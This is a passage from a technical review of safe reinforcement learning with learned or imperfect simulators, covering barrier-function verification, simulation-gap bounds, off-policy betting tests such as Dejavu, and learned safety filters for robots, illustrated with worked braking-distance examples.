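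As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, then tested each policy on the real machine, with five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on both machines. Ordinary training over the same varied parameters met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. Tightening the limit also failed on the car. SPiDR performed the car's task better than the less cautious policies because they overshot the target.

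With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier robust method run on its default settings, it followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. A few dozen short trials can't rule out rare falls with SPiDR, and a policy that stays within the cost limit can still incur some cost.

It is uncertain whether a learned simulator would give the same result. Varying the friction in a physics simulator makes its predictions differ wherever friction matters. But networks trained on recordings from one floor may all predict the same motion, as Khan and Šiljak found, which leaves no disagreement to penalize. SPiDR's safety proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error, and this assumption fails when the networks share an error.

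### Learning about violations from safe recordings

SMBPO and CAP learn partly from real violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the recordings contain no unsafe transitions, or at most 100. For example, if an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot would have crashed a moment later.

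The PROCO method first gives a large language model a written description of the danger and asks it to write a cost function that is stricter than necessary. A program checks that the function flags every known unsafe example and that the share of safe data it flags falls within a chosen range. If either check fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.

PROCO then starts short rollouts from recorded states in a learned dynamics model, adds noise to the policy's actions, and keeps the rollouts that reach a flagged state. It uses these rollouts and the most pessimistic network in the ensemble to learn which recorded states lead to danger. The strict cost function also makes the predictions easier, because rollouts reach the flagged region sooner and prediction errors have fewer steps to accumulate.

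In the braking example, suppose the function flags everything within 2 metres of the wall. A policy that relies on the model's braking force would start braking 10.33 metres away, and the real vehicle would stop 33 centimetres short of the wall. At 20 m/s, the same policy would start braking 35.3 metres away, but the real vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall. The fixed 2-metre margin is too small at this speed because the model's error in stopping distance grows with speed.

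Xue and colleagues report improvements of over 400% in safety performance on datasets without violations, across simulated tasks in which the goal is zero cost. But a policy whose cost fell from 50 to 10 would be a fivefold improvement and still miss that goal. The method also relies on a model to predict how crashes happen, even though the model has never been trained on one. The strict cost function reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

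*SafeDojo* (2026) applies safe training to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. It trains the policy entirely inside a model that generates video, so the policy can try dangerous actions without a real robot carrying them out. Errors still build up from one block of predicted frames to the next. To make the video model more robust, its training sometimes freezes its input frames, so that it learns to cope with one kind of faulty history. This may make long rollouts more stable, but it doesn't teach the model about dangers missing from the training videos.

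### Repairing the model instead

Every penalty reduces performance somewhat, because the policy also avoids states where the model is uncertain but right. Correcting the model avoids this loss. The most direct way is to collect more data in the states the policy visits, as MBPO does throughout training. Extra recordings made the HL-3 tokamak model more accurate and led to better policies in Kieto's battle game.

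The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Kidambi and colleagues ran MOReL on datasets of equal size, some recorded with a random policy and some with a partly trained one. Using the partly trained policy's data raised the final return from 2,354 to 3,642 on Hopper and from 1,290 to 3,709 on Walker2d. No penalty could have made up for the weaker data, because a penalty only discourages the policy from visiting certain states.

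Collecting such data can mean putting the machine in danger. In the method they call RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues use human judgement instead. A person watches two simulated runs and picks the one that looks more physically realistic, and the answer trains the dynamics model directly. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to runs A and B, the standard formula for learning from such comparisons is

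$$P(\text{A looks more realistic})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the model so that this probability matches the answers, which makes implausible runs less likely relative to plausible ones. Language-model developers use the same formula to learn which of two responses people prefer, but they train a reward model with it instead of a dynamics model.

People comparing two runs must be asked which is more realistic. In an example from the paper, one run reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps to go around. A person judging realism would pick the second run, but a person judging task performance might pick the first, which would reinforce the error that the policy is exploiting.

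To save effort, RENEW selects which pairs to show, but each answer still carries very little information. At ten seconds per pair, 1,000 answers take almost three hours and give 1,000 binary choices, while an hour of recorded walking gives 180,000 transitions with 45 measurements each. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two runs, so the preferred run can still be wrong.

People can easily spot a robot passing through a wall, but they probably wouldn't notice a vehicle stopping in 8.3 metres when it should need 10, because both stops look realistic. Human comparisons could therefore remove impossible shortcuts without putting a machine at risk, but the braking distance would still have to come from measurements.

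## Can a controller be proved safe using a neural dynamics model?

An engineer can prove a controller safe for a small enough dynamics model, but the proof applies only to the model. In the braking example, the model's vehicle provably stops one metre from the wall, yet the real one hits it. To cover the real vehicle, the proof has to allow for the largest possible difference between the model and the vehicle. If the engineer knows only that the real deceleration is at least 5 m/s², the vehicle could need 10 metres to stop. It has only 9.33, so the proof correctly fails.

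A proof is still worth having because it covers every starting state in a region, including those no one tested. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that checking the policy network's outputs alone is not enough, because each action changes what the policy observes next. The proof therefore also needs a model of the surroundings. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, used one to check networks that steer aircraft away from collisions. They divided the possible inputs into cells, found every action the network could choose within each cell, and assumed the worst one. This gave an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe outcome, but they assumed that the model supplying the probabilities of the aircraft's movements was right. A learned simulator makes the proof harder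 because that model is also a neural network.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B gives every state a number that is high where the system is unsafe. If B can rise only slowly on average, the system is unlikely to become unsafe soon. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, apply this to a network f that predicts the next state under a fixed policy, with random noise v added at each step:

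$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k)+v_k .$$

B has to meet four conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
B(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{at every state,}\\
B(x)&\le \eta &&\text{at every starting state,}\\
B(x)&\ge 1 &&\text{at every unsafe state,}\\
\mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1})\mid x_k=x]&\le B(x)+\beta &&\text{at every safe state.}
\end{aligned}$$

The chance of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most η + βN. To see why, suppose each run is frozen when it becomes unsafe. B starts at η or less and rises by at most β per step on average, so its average after N steps is at most η + βN. B ends at 1 or more in every unsafe run and is never negative, so the share of unsafe runs cannot be larger than that average.

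If η = 0.01, β = 0.0005 and N = 100, the chance of becoming unsafe is at most η + βN = 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. At 50 steps a second, this means the system stays safe for two seconds with a probability of at least 94%. The guaranteed probability falls to 49% for 20 seconds and to zero for about 40 seconds.

### Adding the model's error

Now suppose the machine's next state can differ from the prediction by up to 0.01, and B changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. A step on the machine can then raise B by 0.005 more than a step in the model. This increases β from 0.0005 to 0.0055, and the guarantee becomes

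$$1-(0.01+100\times 0.0055)=0.44 .$$

| Largest model error per step | β | Guaranteed safety over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 94% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 90% |
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 44% |
| 0.02 | 0.0105 | None |

A guarantee of 90% requires a model about twelve times more accurate than one with an error of 0.01. The real machine's chance of staying safe may be well above 44%, because the calculation assumes that every error pushes the machine as far as possible towards danger.

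Unlike the simulation lemma, this guarantee weakens only slightly when a displacement is tiny. It also has no factor for errors that multiply from step to step. But if the system magnifies small differences, it is harder to find a B that is both gently sloped and slow to rise, so instability still weakens the guarantee.

### Replacing the network with linear bounds

The fourth condition has to hold at infinitely many states, and a neural network is too irregular to check directly. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe states into regions and enclose the network between two linear functions in each:

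$$\underline{A}x+\underline{b}\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\overline{A}x+\overline{b}.$$

These bounds come from the network's individual units. The most common type, a ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input can be anywhere from −1 to 2, the output is never above the straight line that runs from 0 at one end to 2 at the other. At an input of 0, that line allows an output of 0.67, but the true output is 0. Splitting the region at 0 removes this gap because the ReLU is exactly linear on each side. Smaller regions therefore give tighter bounds. Extra layers loosen the bounds because the gaps in one layer carry over to the next.

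A solver then searches for a polynomial B that meets the fourth condition for every next state between the two bounds, while making η + βN as small as possible. It expresses the conditions as sums of squares, which are never negative, so a solution proves that the conditions hold.

These are some of the results:

| System | Numbers in the state | Hidden layers × units | Regions | Guaranteed safety | Time |
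|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 99.5% | 26 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 49% | 6 minutes |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 60% | 3.7 hours |
| Husky wheeled robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 38% | 6.7 hours |
| Husky wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0% | 2.9 hours |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 9% | 26 minutes |

A low percentage doesn't mean the system is dangerous. With 480 regions, the guarantee for the pendulum fell from 99.5% with one hidden layer to 92% with two, 79% with three and 12% with five. All four networks model the same pendulum, so most of the drop probably comes from looser bounds.

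The percentages may also cover only very short runs. The published β values and guarantees fit the formula only for N = 1, unless each listed β is already a total for the whole run. If β is per step, the pendulum's value of 0.005 would lower its guarantee from 99.5% to about 50% over 100 steps.

Where the guarantee was below 95%, Mazouz and colleagues added a correction to the control in regions where B could rise too fast. The correction pushes the predicted state towards the point where B is lowest. With linear bounds, this raised the guarantee to at least 95% in all but two cases and cut β to one in a million. But the method assumes that the correction's effect on the state is known, and the cart needed the correction in every region. The certified controller is then the trained policy plus the correction.

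For the Husky, Mazouz and colleagues trained a dynamics model and a policy, used the pair to generate data, and trained a third network to imitate them. Their proof covers the third network, so even a guarantee for the original pair, let alone a real Husky, would have to allow for the imitation error.

Mazouz and colleagues identify the division into regions as the bottleneck. Even splitting the range of each of ANYmal D's 45 measurements in two would give about 35 trillion regions. For RWM-U, the barrier function would also have to cover the network's memory, which adds 512 numbers to the state.

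### A yes/no variable for each undecided unit

Linear bounds include outputs that the network can never produce. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, avoid this slack by describing each ReLU exactly. They first calculate a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the unit's input ẑ. If u is at most 0, the output z is always 0, and if l is at least 0, z always equals ẑ. Otherwise the sign is undecided, and they add a variable d that can only be 0 or 1:

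$$z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\ge 0,\qquad z\le \hat z-l(1-d),\qquad z\le u\,d .$$

These inequalities force z to equal ẑ when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. The whole network becomes a set of linear inequalities with some yes/no variables, known as a *mixed-integer program*. A solver can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists.

In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination. Ten undecided units give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Solvers usually rule out most of them early, but the time still rises quickly with the size of the network. Wei and Liu measured the average time to choose one action for a simulated vehicle with four state variables, and stopped at two seconds:

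| Units per hidden layer | 2-layer network | 3-layer network | 4-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 s | 0.34 s | 0.88 s |
| 100 | 0.10 s | 1.65 s | Stopped |
| 200 | 0.29 s | Stopped | Stopped |
| 300 | 0.70 s | – | – |
| 500 | Stopped | – | – |

A robot that receives fifty commands a second has 0.02 seconds for each, which is too short even for the smallest of these networks. A proof made before deployment could take hours, but it would have to cover all states rather than one. The encoding also applies only to ReLUs, so an engineer would first have to approximate RWM-U's recurrent layers, which use smooth functions and multiply their outputs together.

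Wei and Liu use the encoding to choose actions during operation. A safe next step is not enough if the vehicle is already going too fast to stop. With a safety measure based only on the distance to an obstacle, the vehicle broke the constraint in all 100 test tasks. They then fitted a measure that also included approach speed, so that a safe action always remained available, and the vehicle had no violations in 100 tasks. To prove that such an action exists everywhere, they need a dense sample of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

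Wei and Liu ran these tests inside the network to avoid any mismatch with the real dynamics. They found no violations, which confirms that the method works on the model, but they say the same actions may be unsafe on the real system.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact solvers still cope poorly with larger networks. The paper returns to linear bounds and extends them to the network's gradient, because its safety condition depends on how fast the barrier function B changes in continuous time. A computer can check many regions in parallel and subdivide those where the bounds are too loose. The method handles larger networks than earlier exact methods, but only B is a neural network. The dynamics are known equations, so the result does not directly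 help with a learned simulator.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool for verifying neural dynamics. DiffReach starts with a box that contains every possible initial state, calculates a set that must contain all the next states, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets touches an unsafe state, every run in the model is safe for that many steps. On a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units, DiffReach computed ten steps in about a hundredth of the time an established method needed, but with slightly looser bounds.

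The sets can grow too large to be useful, because each one includes some states that the system can't reach, and these carry over into the next calculation. For a learned quadrotor model, the typical set had 1.3 times the volume found by sampling, and 1.9 times over a horizon five times as long. For a neural controller in continuous time, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6, and 42% of the runs produced infinitely large sets. Splitting the box of starting states into eight reduced that share to 24%.

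Engineers can also train a model to be easier to verify. Shen and Chou added a penalty for large sets to the training loss, which made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly worse. A model trained only for accuracy may therefore be unnecessarily hard to verify.

Shen and Chou's largest test had 72 state variables, more than the 45 for ANYmal D. Their method took 0.2 seconds to bound the motion of six linked drones over 100 steps. But the drones appear to follow written equations rather than a learned network, and they don't touch the ground. Shen and Chou list long horizons and frequent contacts as remaining difficulties, and a walking robot trained over 100-step rollouts has both. They ran their planner on a real robot arm that pushed a block, at about ten plans a second. They call this test qualitative, and their guarantees apply only to the learned dynamics.

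*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) still describes barrier certificates as difficult to compute for systems with many state variables, especially when the dynamics are unknown. It avoids this difficulty for *monotone* systems, in which a state that starts higher than another in every variable stays at least as high. For these systems, checking a finite set of conditions at boundaries is enough. A swinging leg, like a pendulum, is not monotone. If two identical pendulums are released from the right, the one that starts further right is further left half a swing later.

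### Measuring the gap with simulation-gap functions

None of these methods measures the gap between the model and the machine. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, use data to estimate a similar gap, between a simple formula f and a detailed simulator with random effects. They look for a function γ that bounds the difference between the formula's next state and the simulator's average next state, for every state x and command u.

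They first choose sample states so densely that every possible state is within a distance ε of one. From each sample, they run the simulator for one step with every command, repeat this 1,000 times, and average the results. They fit the smallest function g that covers the differences at the samples, and then add two allowances:

$$\gamma(x,u)=g(x,u)+L\varepsilon+\delta .$$

Here L is a smoothness constant that limits how much the difference can change between samples, and δ allows for error in the averages. When designing a controller for the formula, an engineer can then treat γ as the size of an unknown disturbance.

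Sangeerth and colleagues ran their main test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with three state variables and 441 possible commands. With a controller from an earlier method that ignored randomness, the robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the new controller, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and they state a guarantee of 95.95%.

The test result is encouraging, but the published numbers do not support that guarantee:

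- **Samples.** Covering the robot's state space at the stated ε of 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million samples. With 441 commands and 1,000 repeats, that is about two trillion simulated steps, or almost 70 million a second over the reported 8.7 hours. The data collection must have used a shortcut, perhaps because a robot on a flat floor moves the same way wherever it stands.
- **Size of the gap.** The reported γ for the robot's position is about 0.11 per step, but the robot can move only 0.01 in a step. Putting the published constants into the formula gives about 0.02 instead. Either disturbance would be larger than the controller could correct, so it is hard to see how the proof could rule out a collision.
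- **Confidence.** The stated formula and variance limits give a confidence of about 57%, not 95.95%. The formula also limits the chance of error for one state and command at a time, while the proof uses it for all of them at once without adding up those chances.

The guarantee also covers only the average path. If half the runs veered a metre left into a wall and the other half veered a metre right, the average path would still go safely down the middle.

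Most importantly, both models being compared run on a computer. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work. On a robot, someone would have to restore the exact same position and speed before each repeat. If that took ten seconds, 1,000 repeats of a single command from a single state would take almost three hours.

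### Assuming a bound on the error

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, assume a limit on the model's error instead of deriving one. Their method, SafeDPA, trains a policy and a neural dynamics model in simulation and refines the model with a little real data. On the machine, a safety filter uses the model to replace any action that it judges unsafe with the nearest acceptable one. The filter works with a function h that is at least 0 at safe states, such as the distance to a wall, and requires the predicted next state to satisfy

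$$h(\hat x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)+m .$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly h may fall, and m is a margin for model error. If the prediction of h can be wrong by at most m, the real next value is at least (1−α)h(xₜ), so a system that starts safe stays safe. With α = 0.1 and a possible error of 2 centimetres, the filter lets the vehicle approach to 20 centimetres from the wall and requires it to back away if it is any closer.

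To calculate the margin m, an engineer needs the largest error of the dynamics model over all states, actions and surroundings. The formula also includes smoothness constants and the error of a second network, which estimates conditions such as drag from recent motion. The theorem as printed subtracts the margin, which would loosen the condition, but the filter adds it, as the argument requires. The filter also works only if an acceptable action exists, and none exists for a vehicle that is already too close to stop in time.

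Xiao and colleagues tested SafeDPA on a model racing car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They refined the dynamics model with about 20,000 real transitions, or 17 minutes of driving, which made it roughly ten times more accurate. In some tests the car dragged a box or a chair that it had never encountered in training.

| Method | Safety rate, car alone | With a box | With a chair |
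|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| SafeDPA without real data | 34% | 70% | 45% |
| Policy trained with a collision penalty (RMA-P) | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The filter and the real data clearly helped. But if the theorem's conditions had held, the safety rate would have been 100% in every column. Either the margin was too small for the model's error or another condition failed. This happened most often with the car alone, the setting in which the real data was collected. Xiao and colleagues say that an engineer can estimate the margin statistically, but that exact error bounds are hard to find.

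### Checking the assumptions on a real machine

A model's error can exceed the largest error found in a set of recordings, so an engineer needs a smoothness constant to bound the error between measured states, as in the simulation-gap method. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes other methods that also combine smoothness constants with samples on a grid, which lets them guarantee safety without a separate check afterwards.

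Suppose the measured errors are at most 0.01 and the error changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.05 of a measured one, the error is at most 0.06 everywhere. In the barrier example above, an error of 0.02 was enough to remove the guarantee, so the measurements would have to be much closer together.

Even a coarse grid quickly becomes impossible to measure. With ten values per state variable and fifty measurements a second, a single pass takes:

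| State variables | Grid points | Measuring time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 5.6 hours |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 630 years |

These times do not include testing different actions, repeating measurements, or putting the machine into each state. The barrier conditions require measurements right up to the edge of the safe region, where a robot could easily fall, but not at unsafe states.

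The smoothness constant is also hard to check. Sangeerth and colleagues consider the assumption mild because the constant can be estimated from data, but the real system may change more steeply than it does anywhere in the data. If a robot's foot touches the ground between two measured states, for example, the estimate can be far too low. The assumption is more reasonable for a wheeled robot on a smooth floor or a slow industrial process with a few variables. Known physics can also help in these cases, for example by limiting how far a vehicle can move in one step.

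Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated error range, such as one from conformal prediction, to their sets. The range requires data only from states the policy visits, and 19 runs of the finished policy are enough for a 95% range. If that range allowed one-step errors of up to 0.0008, the barrier example would guarantee 90% safety within the range, or about 85% after subtracting the 5% chance of leaving it. Random noise would make the measured errors larger and the guarantee weaker. The engineer would also have to run the policy on the machine 19 times before having any proof that it is safe.

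## Can data from the real system catch what the model gets wrong?

Real data can reveal errors that no check inside the model would show. Before deployment, an engineer can use recordings of the machine to estimate how well a new policy would perform on it, though this takes a lot of data. During operation, a safety filter can compare each prediction with what actually happened and become more cautious when they differ, but this can happen too late to prevent an accident.

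### Testing a policy without running it

Tangri and Calliess propose a test called Dejavu for a machine that already has a safe policy, the *baseline*. Engineers train a replacement, the *candidate*, in a simulator. They then use recorded runs of the baseline to estimate the candidate's cost on the real machine, so the candidate doesn't control the machine until it passes.

Suppose that in some situation the baseline drives fast 20% of the time and slowly 80%, while the candidate would drive fast 40% of the time. On the real machine, one fast drive in ten ends in a collision and slow drives never do, so the baseline collides in 2% of cases. To estimate the candidate's rate, the engineer gives each recorded fast drive a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each slow drive a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted collision rate is 4%, the rate the candidate would have had.

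A run contains many such choices. Its weight is the probability of the whole run under the candidate π̃, divided by its probability under the baseline π:

$$\frac{d_0(s_0)\prod_i \tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}{d_0(s_0)\prod_i \pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)}=\prod_i\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)} .$$

Here d₀ is the real distribution of starting states and P is the real machine's next-state distribution. Both are unknown, but they cancel, leaving only action probabilities, which the engineer can calculate from the two policies. The simulator does not appear in the formula, so a poor simulator will produce candidates that fail the test but won't weaken the test's guarantee.

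Dejavu weights each cost only by the actions up to that point. If w_t is the product of the ratios up to step *t*, the candidate's real cost return is

$$J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,w_t\,c_t\Big],$$

where the average is over real runs of the baseline.

### Betting against the cost limit

An average over a few hundred runs could be low by luck, so the test needs an upper bound on the true average. Dejavu gets one by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, run after run, that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Let Y be a run's weighted cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *m* be the cost limit on the same scale. After each run, the capital becomes

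$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The gambler has to fix the stake λₙ before seeing run *n*. Cheap runs raise the capital and costly ones lower it.

If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bets at best break even on average. Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. If an engineer accepts candidates only when the capital reaches 20, an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Because this bound covers the entire history, the engineer can check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Most ordinary tests lose their guarantee when someone keeps checking until the result looks good.

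Every new candidate is another chance to make a mistake, so Dejavu divides a total error budget over an unlimited sequence of tests. In the simplest version, successive tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the budget, which add up to the whole. Dejavu improves on this by reusing a passing candidate's share for later tests. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. The probability that every policy ever deployed is within the limit should then be at least 90%.

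*The Certification Exponent* (2026) uses a similar betting test to certify that a new policy is better than the deployed one. It adds bets on the recorded actions, at the odds the deployed policy gave them.

### What the test needs

The method needs a safe baseline, which a new kind of machine may not have. The baseline also has to act partly at random. If it always brakes 14 metres from the wall, its recordings contain no information about braking at 9 metres, and reweighting them cannot add it. Policies trained with PPO act randomly during training, but engineers often switch the randomness off on hardware.

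Dejavu also forbids training or choosing the candidate with real data from the current baseline. This rule is easy to follow with a physics simulator, but engineers usually fit a learned simulator to recordings of whatever policy runs the machine. They could set some runs aside for the test, which would preserve the independence the proof relies on. An hour of recorded walking would then have to be split between fitting the simulator and testing the candidate.

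The hardest requirement to meet is that the weights stay below a known limit. Suppose the candidate is 1.05 times as likely as the baseline to take each action in a recorded run. After 100 steps the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and a collision at that point counts as 131 collisions. Since the weights average 1, many other runs must count for very little, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs.

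*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of an importance sampling estimate can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon" and finds it even in very simple problems. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that weighting each cost only by the actions before it doesn't always reduce the variance over a finite number of steps.

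Even very small changes to a walking robot's policy would cause this problem. Suppose the baseline adds random noise to each of ANYmal D's 12 joint targets, and each of the candidate's average targets differs from the baseline's by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The average squared weight is then 1.13 after one step and about 160,000 after 100 steps.

Dejavu caps every cumulative weight at about 2.72. The run with a factor of 1.05 per step reaches this cap after 21 steps. Reducing a weight can only lower the estimated cost, so the cap can make a candidate look safer than it is. In the walking example, only about 13% of the total weight would remain at step 100, and the test could miss most of the cost at that step. To avoid this, Tangri and Calliess penalize candidates in training for departing from the baseline, which keeps each update small. Some other algorithms instead cap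 the factor at each step. With a cap of 1 per step, the expected estimate cannot exceed the baseline's own cost, however dangerous the candidate is.

### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs for each. One simulation stood in for the real system and another, with more favourable settings, served as the simulator, but neither was a learned network. In IcyLake, for example, a move succeeded half the time in the simulator but only 30% to 40% of the time in "reality".

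| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | Real steps used, on average | Weight left after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity (running robot) | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 80% |
| PointGoal (navigation) | Entering a hazard | 8 | 8.65 million | 92% |
| IcyLake (4 × 4 grid) | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 98% |

Dejavu stayed within its guaranteed error rate on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI, an earlier test of the same kind, was safe but hardly improved the policy. CPO, which learns directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. SPiDR was also safe and trained without real data, but choosing its penalty weight required trials in the real environment, which these figures exclude.

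At fifty steps a second, 9.57 million steps take 53 hours of operation. The test is slow because a run's weighted cost on the running task could be anything from 0 to 272, while the limit is 5, so even a run with no cost raises the gambler's capital by less than 1%. The first test requires a capital of 53, so the candidate would need about 430 recorded runs of 1,000 steps to pass, even if none of them had any cost.

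The proof assumes that the cutoff never applies, in which case every entry in the last column would be 100%. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step of the running task, the test could understate the cost return by up to 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because less weight is missing early in a run, when costs count most. The good results therefore support the method experimentally, but the proof does not fully cover them.

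IcyLake has a similar gap. The test adds an allowance for costs after the recorded steps. With the published settings, this allowance is 36.6, far above the limit of 1.4. No candidate could have passed with it, so the experiment presumably counted costs after the end of an episode as zero.

A certificate from Dejavu limits only the *expected* cost, so it still allows an occasional run with a very high cost. The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and that the machine does not change after the engineer makes the recordings.

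### Combining real and simulated trials

Reweighting helps little when the new policy behaves very differently from the old one, so the engineer has to run the new policy itself. A certificate for the training data is no substitute. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies data for safe offline training and then examines the policies trained on it. On one task, three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave policies with costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but two others gave 27.6 and 59.1. Statistics about the selected data were too weakly related to the cost to screen out the bad policies, so a bad one "can only be caught by running it".

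Trials on hardware are expensive, so several methods use simulated trials to get more from a few real ones. SureSim, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreates each real trial in a simulator. If Y is the score in a real trial and *f* the score in its simulated copy, the basic estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j .$$

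The second term is the average over many additional simulated trials, and the first term corrects it. For example, suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 additional simulated trials. If it succeeds in 82% of the paired trials in simulation but only 70% in reality, the estimate is 80 − (82 − 70) = 68%.

A simulator that is always wrong by the same amount is harmless. The simulated scores help only if the difference between paired real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

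Badithela and colleagues tested robot-arm policies in a physics simulator and on hardware. Their method, SureSim, saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and over 20% when it was 0.59. In the second case, leaving out one difficult starting position of the four lowered the correlation to about −0.05, and SureSim then saved nothing. The policy, robot and simulator were the same, so even a useful simulator can stop being informative when the test changes slightly.

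*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) compares the assumptions behind such methods. An earlier method by Vincent and colleagues assumes a limit on the gap between simulation and reality, so its guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong. Like SureSim, a method by Luo and colleagues needs paired trials. Its successor, X4Val, replaces the pairs with a learned predictor, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of trials.

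Their own method uses simulators only to choose bets. Each simulator in a collection predicts the average score and its variance. Before each real trial, the program combines these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far, and uses the result to decide how to bet its capital. Only the real result changes the capital. The resulting range for the true average is therefore valid with any collection of simulators, and bad simulators only make it wider.

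In tests that included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, the ranges were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 trials and 10% narrower with at most 10. A deliberately biased collection gave much less consistent results.

Much of this gain seems to come from better betting rather than from knowledge about the robot. For the two robots whose tests Chen and Weng replayed from recordings, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions with no physics. For the humanoid, three physics simulators narrowed the range faster at first but did about as well overall as much larger collections of artificial distributions. An engineer could also use several learned simulators this way, and any errors they share would not invalidate the result.

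This method needs many trials to rule out rare failures, however good the simulator is. Suppose the engineer wants to reject a failure rate of 1% and no trial fails. The best possible bet multiplies the capital by 1/0.99 after each trial, so the capital takes 299 trials to reach 20. Each trial also runs the policy whose safety is in doubt, so the method is unsuitable when a failure could destroy the machine.

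### Safety filters trained in the simulator

Once the policy is running, a safety filter can replace its most dangerous actions. SafeDPA's filter used a safety function that engineers had written down. Other filters learn theirs inside the simulator, by working out which states still leave a way to avoid failure. They start from a margin l(z), which is negative when state *z* is a failure, and learn a value V with

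$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\,l(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where z′ is the state that the model predicts after action *a*. V(z) is the smallest margin that will occur if the machine does everything it can to stay safe from now on. The filter lets an action through if the value of the predicted next state is above a threshold. Otherwise it takes the safest action it knows.

Such a filter inherits the model's errors. In the braking example, V is the distance left to the wall after braking at full force. At 10 m/s and 9 metres from the wall, the model predicts that the vehicle needs 8.33 metres to stop, so V is 0.67 metres. The real vehicle needs 10 metres, so the true value is −1 metre. With a threshold of half a metre, the filter would let the vehicle continue.

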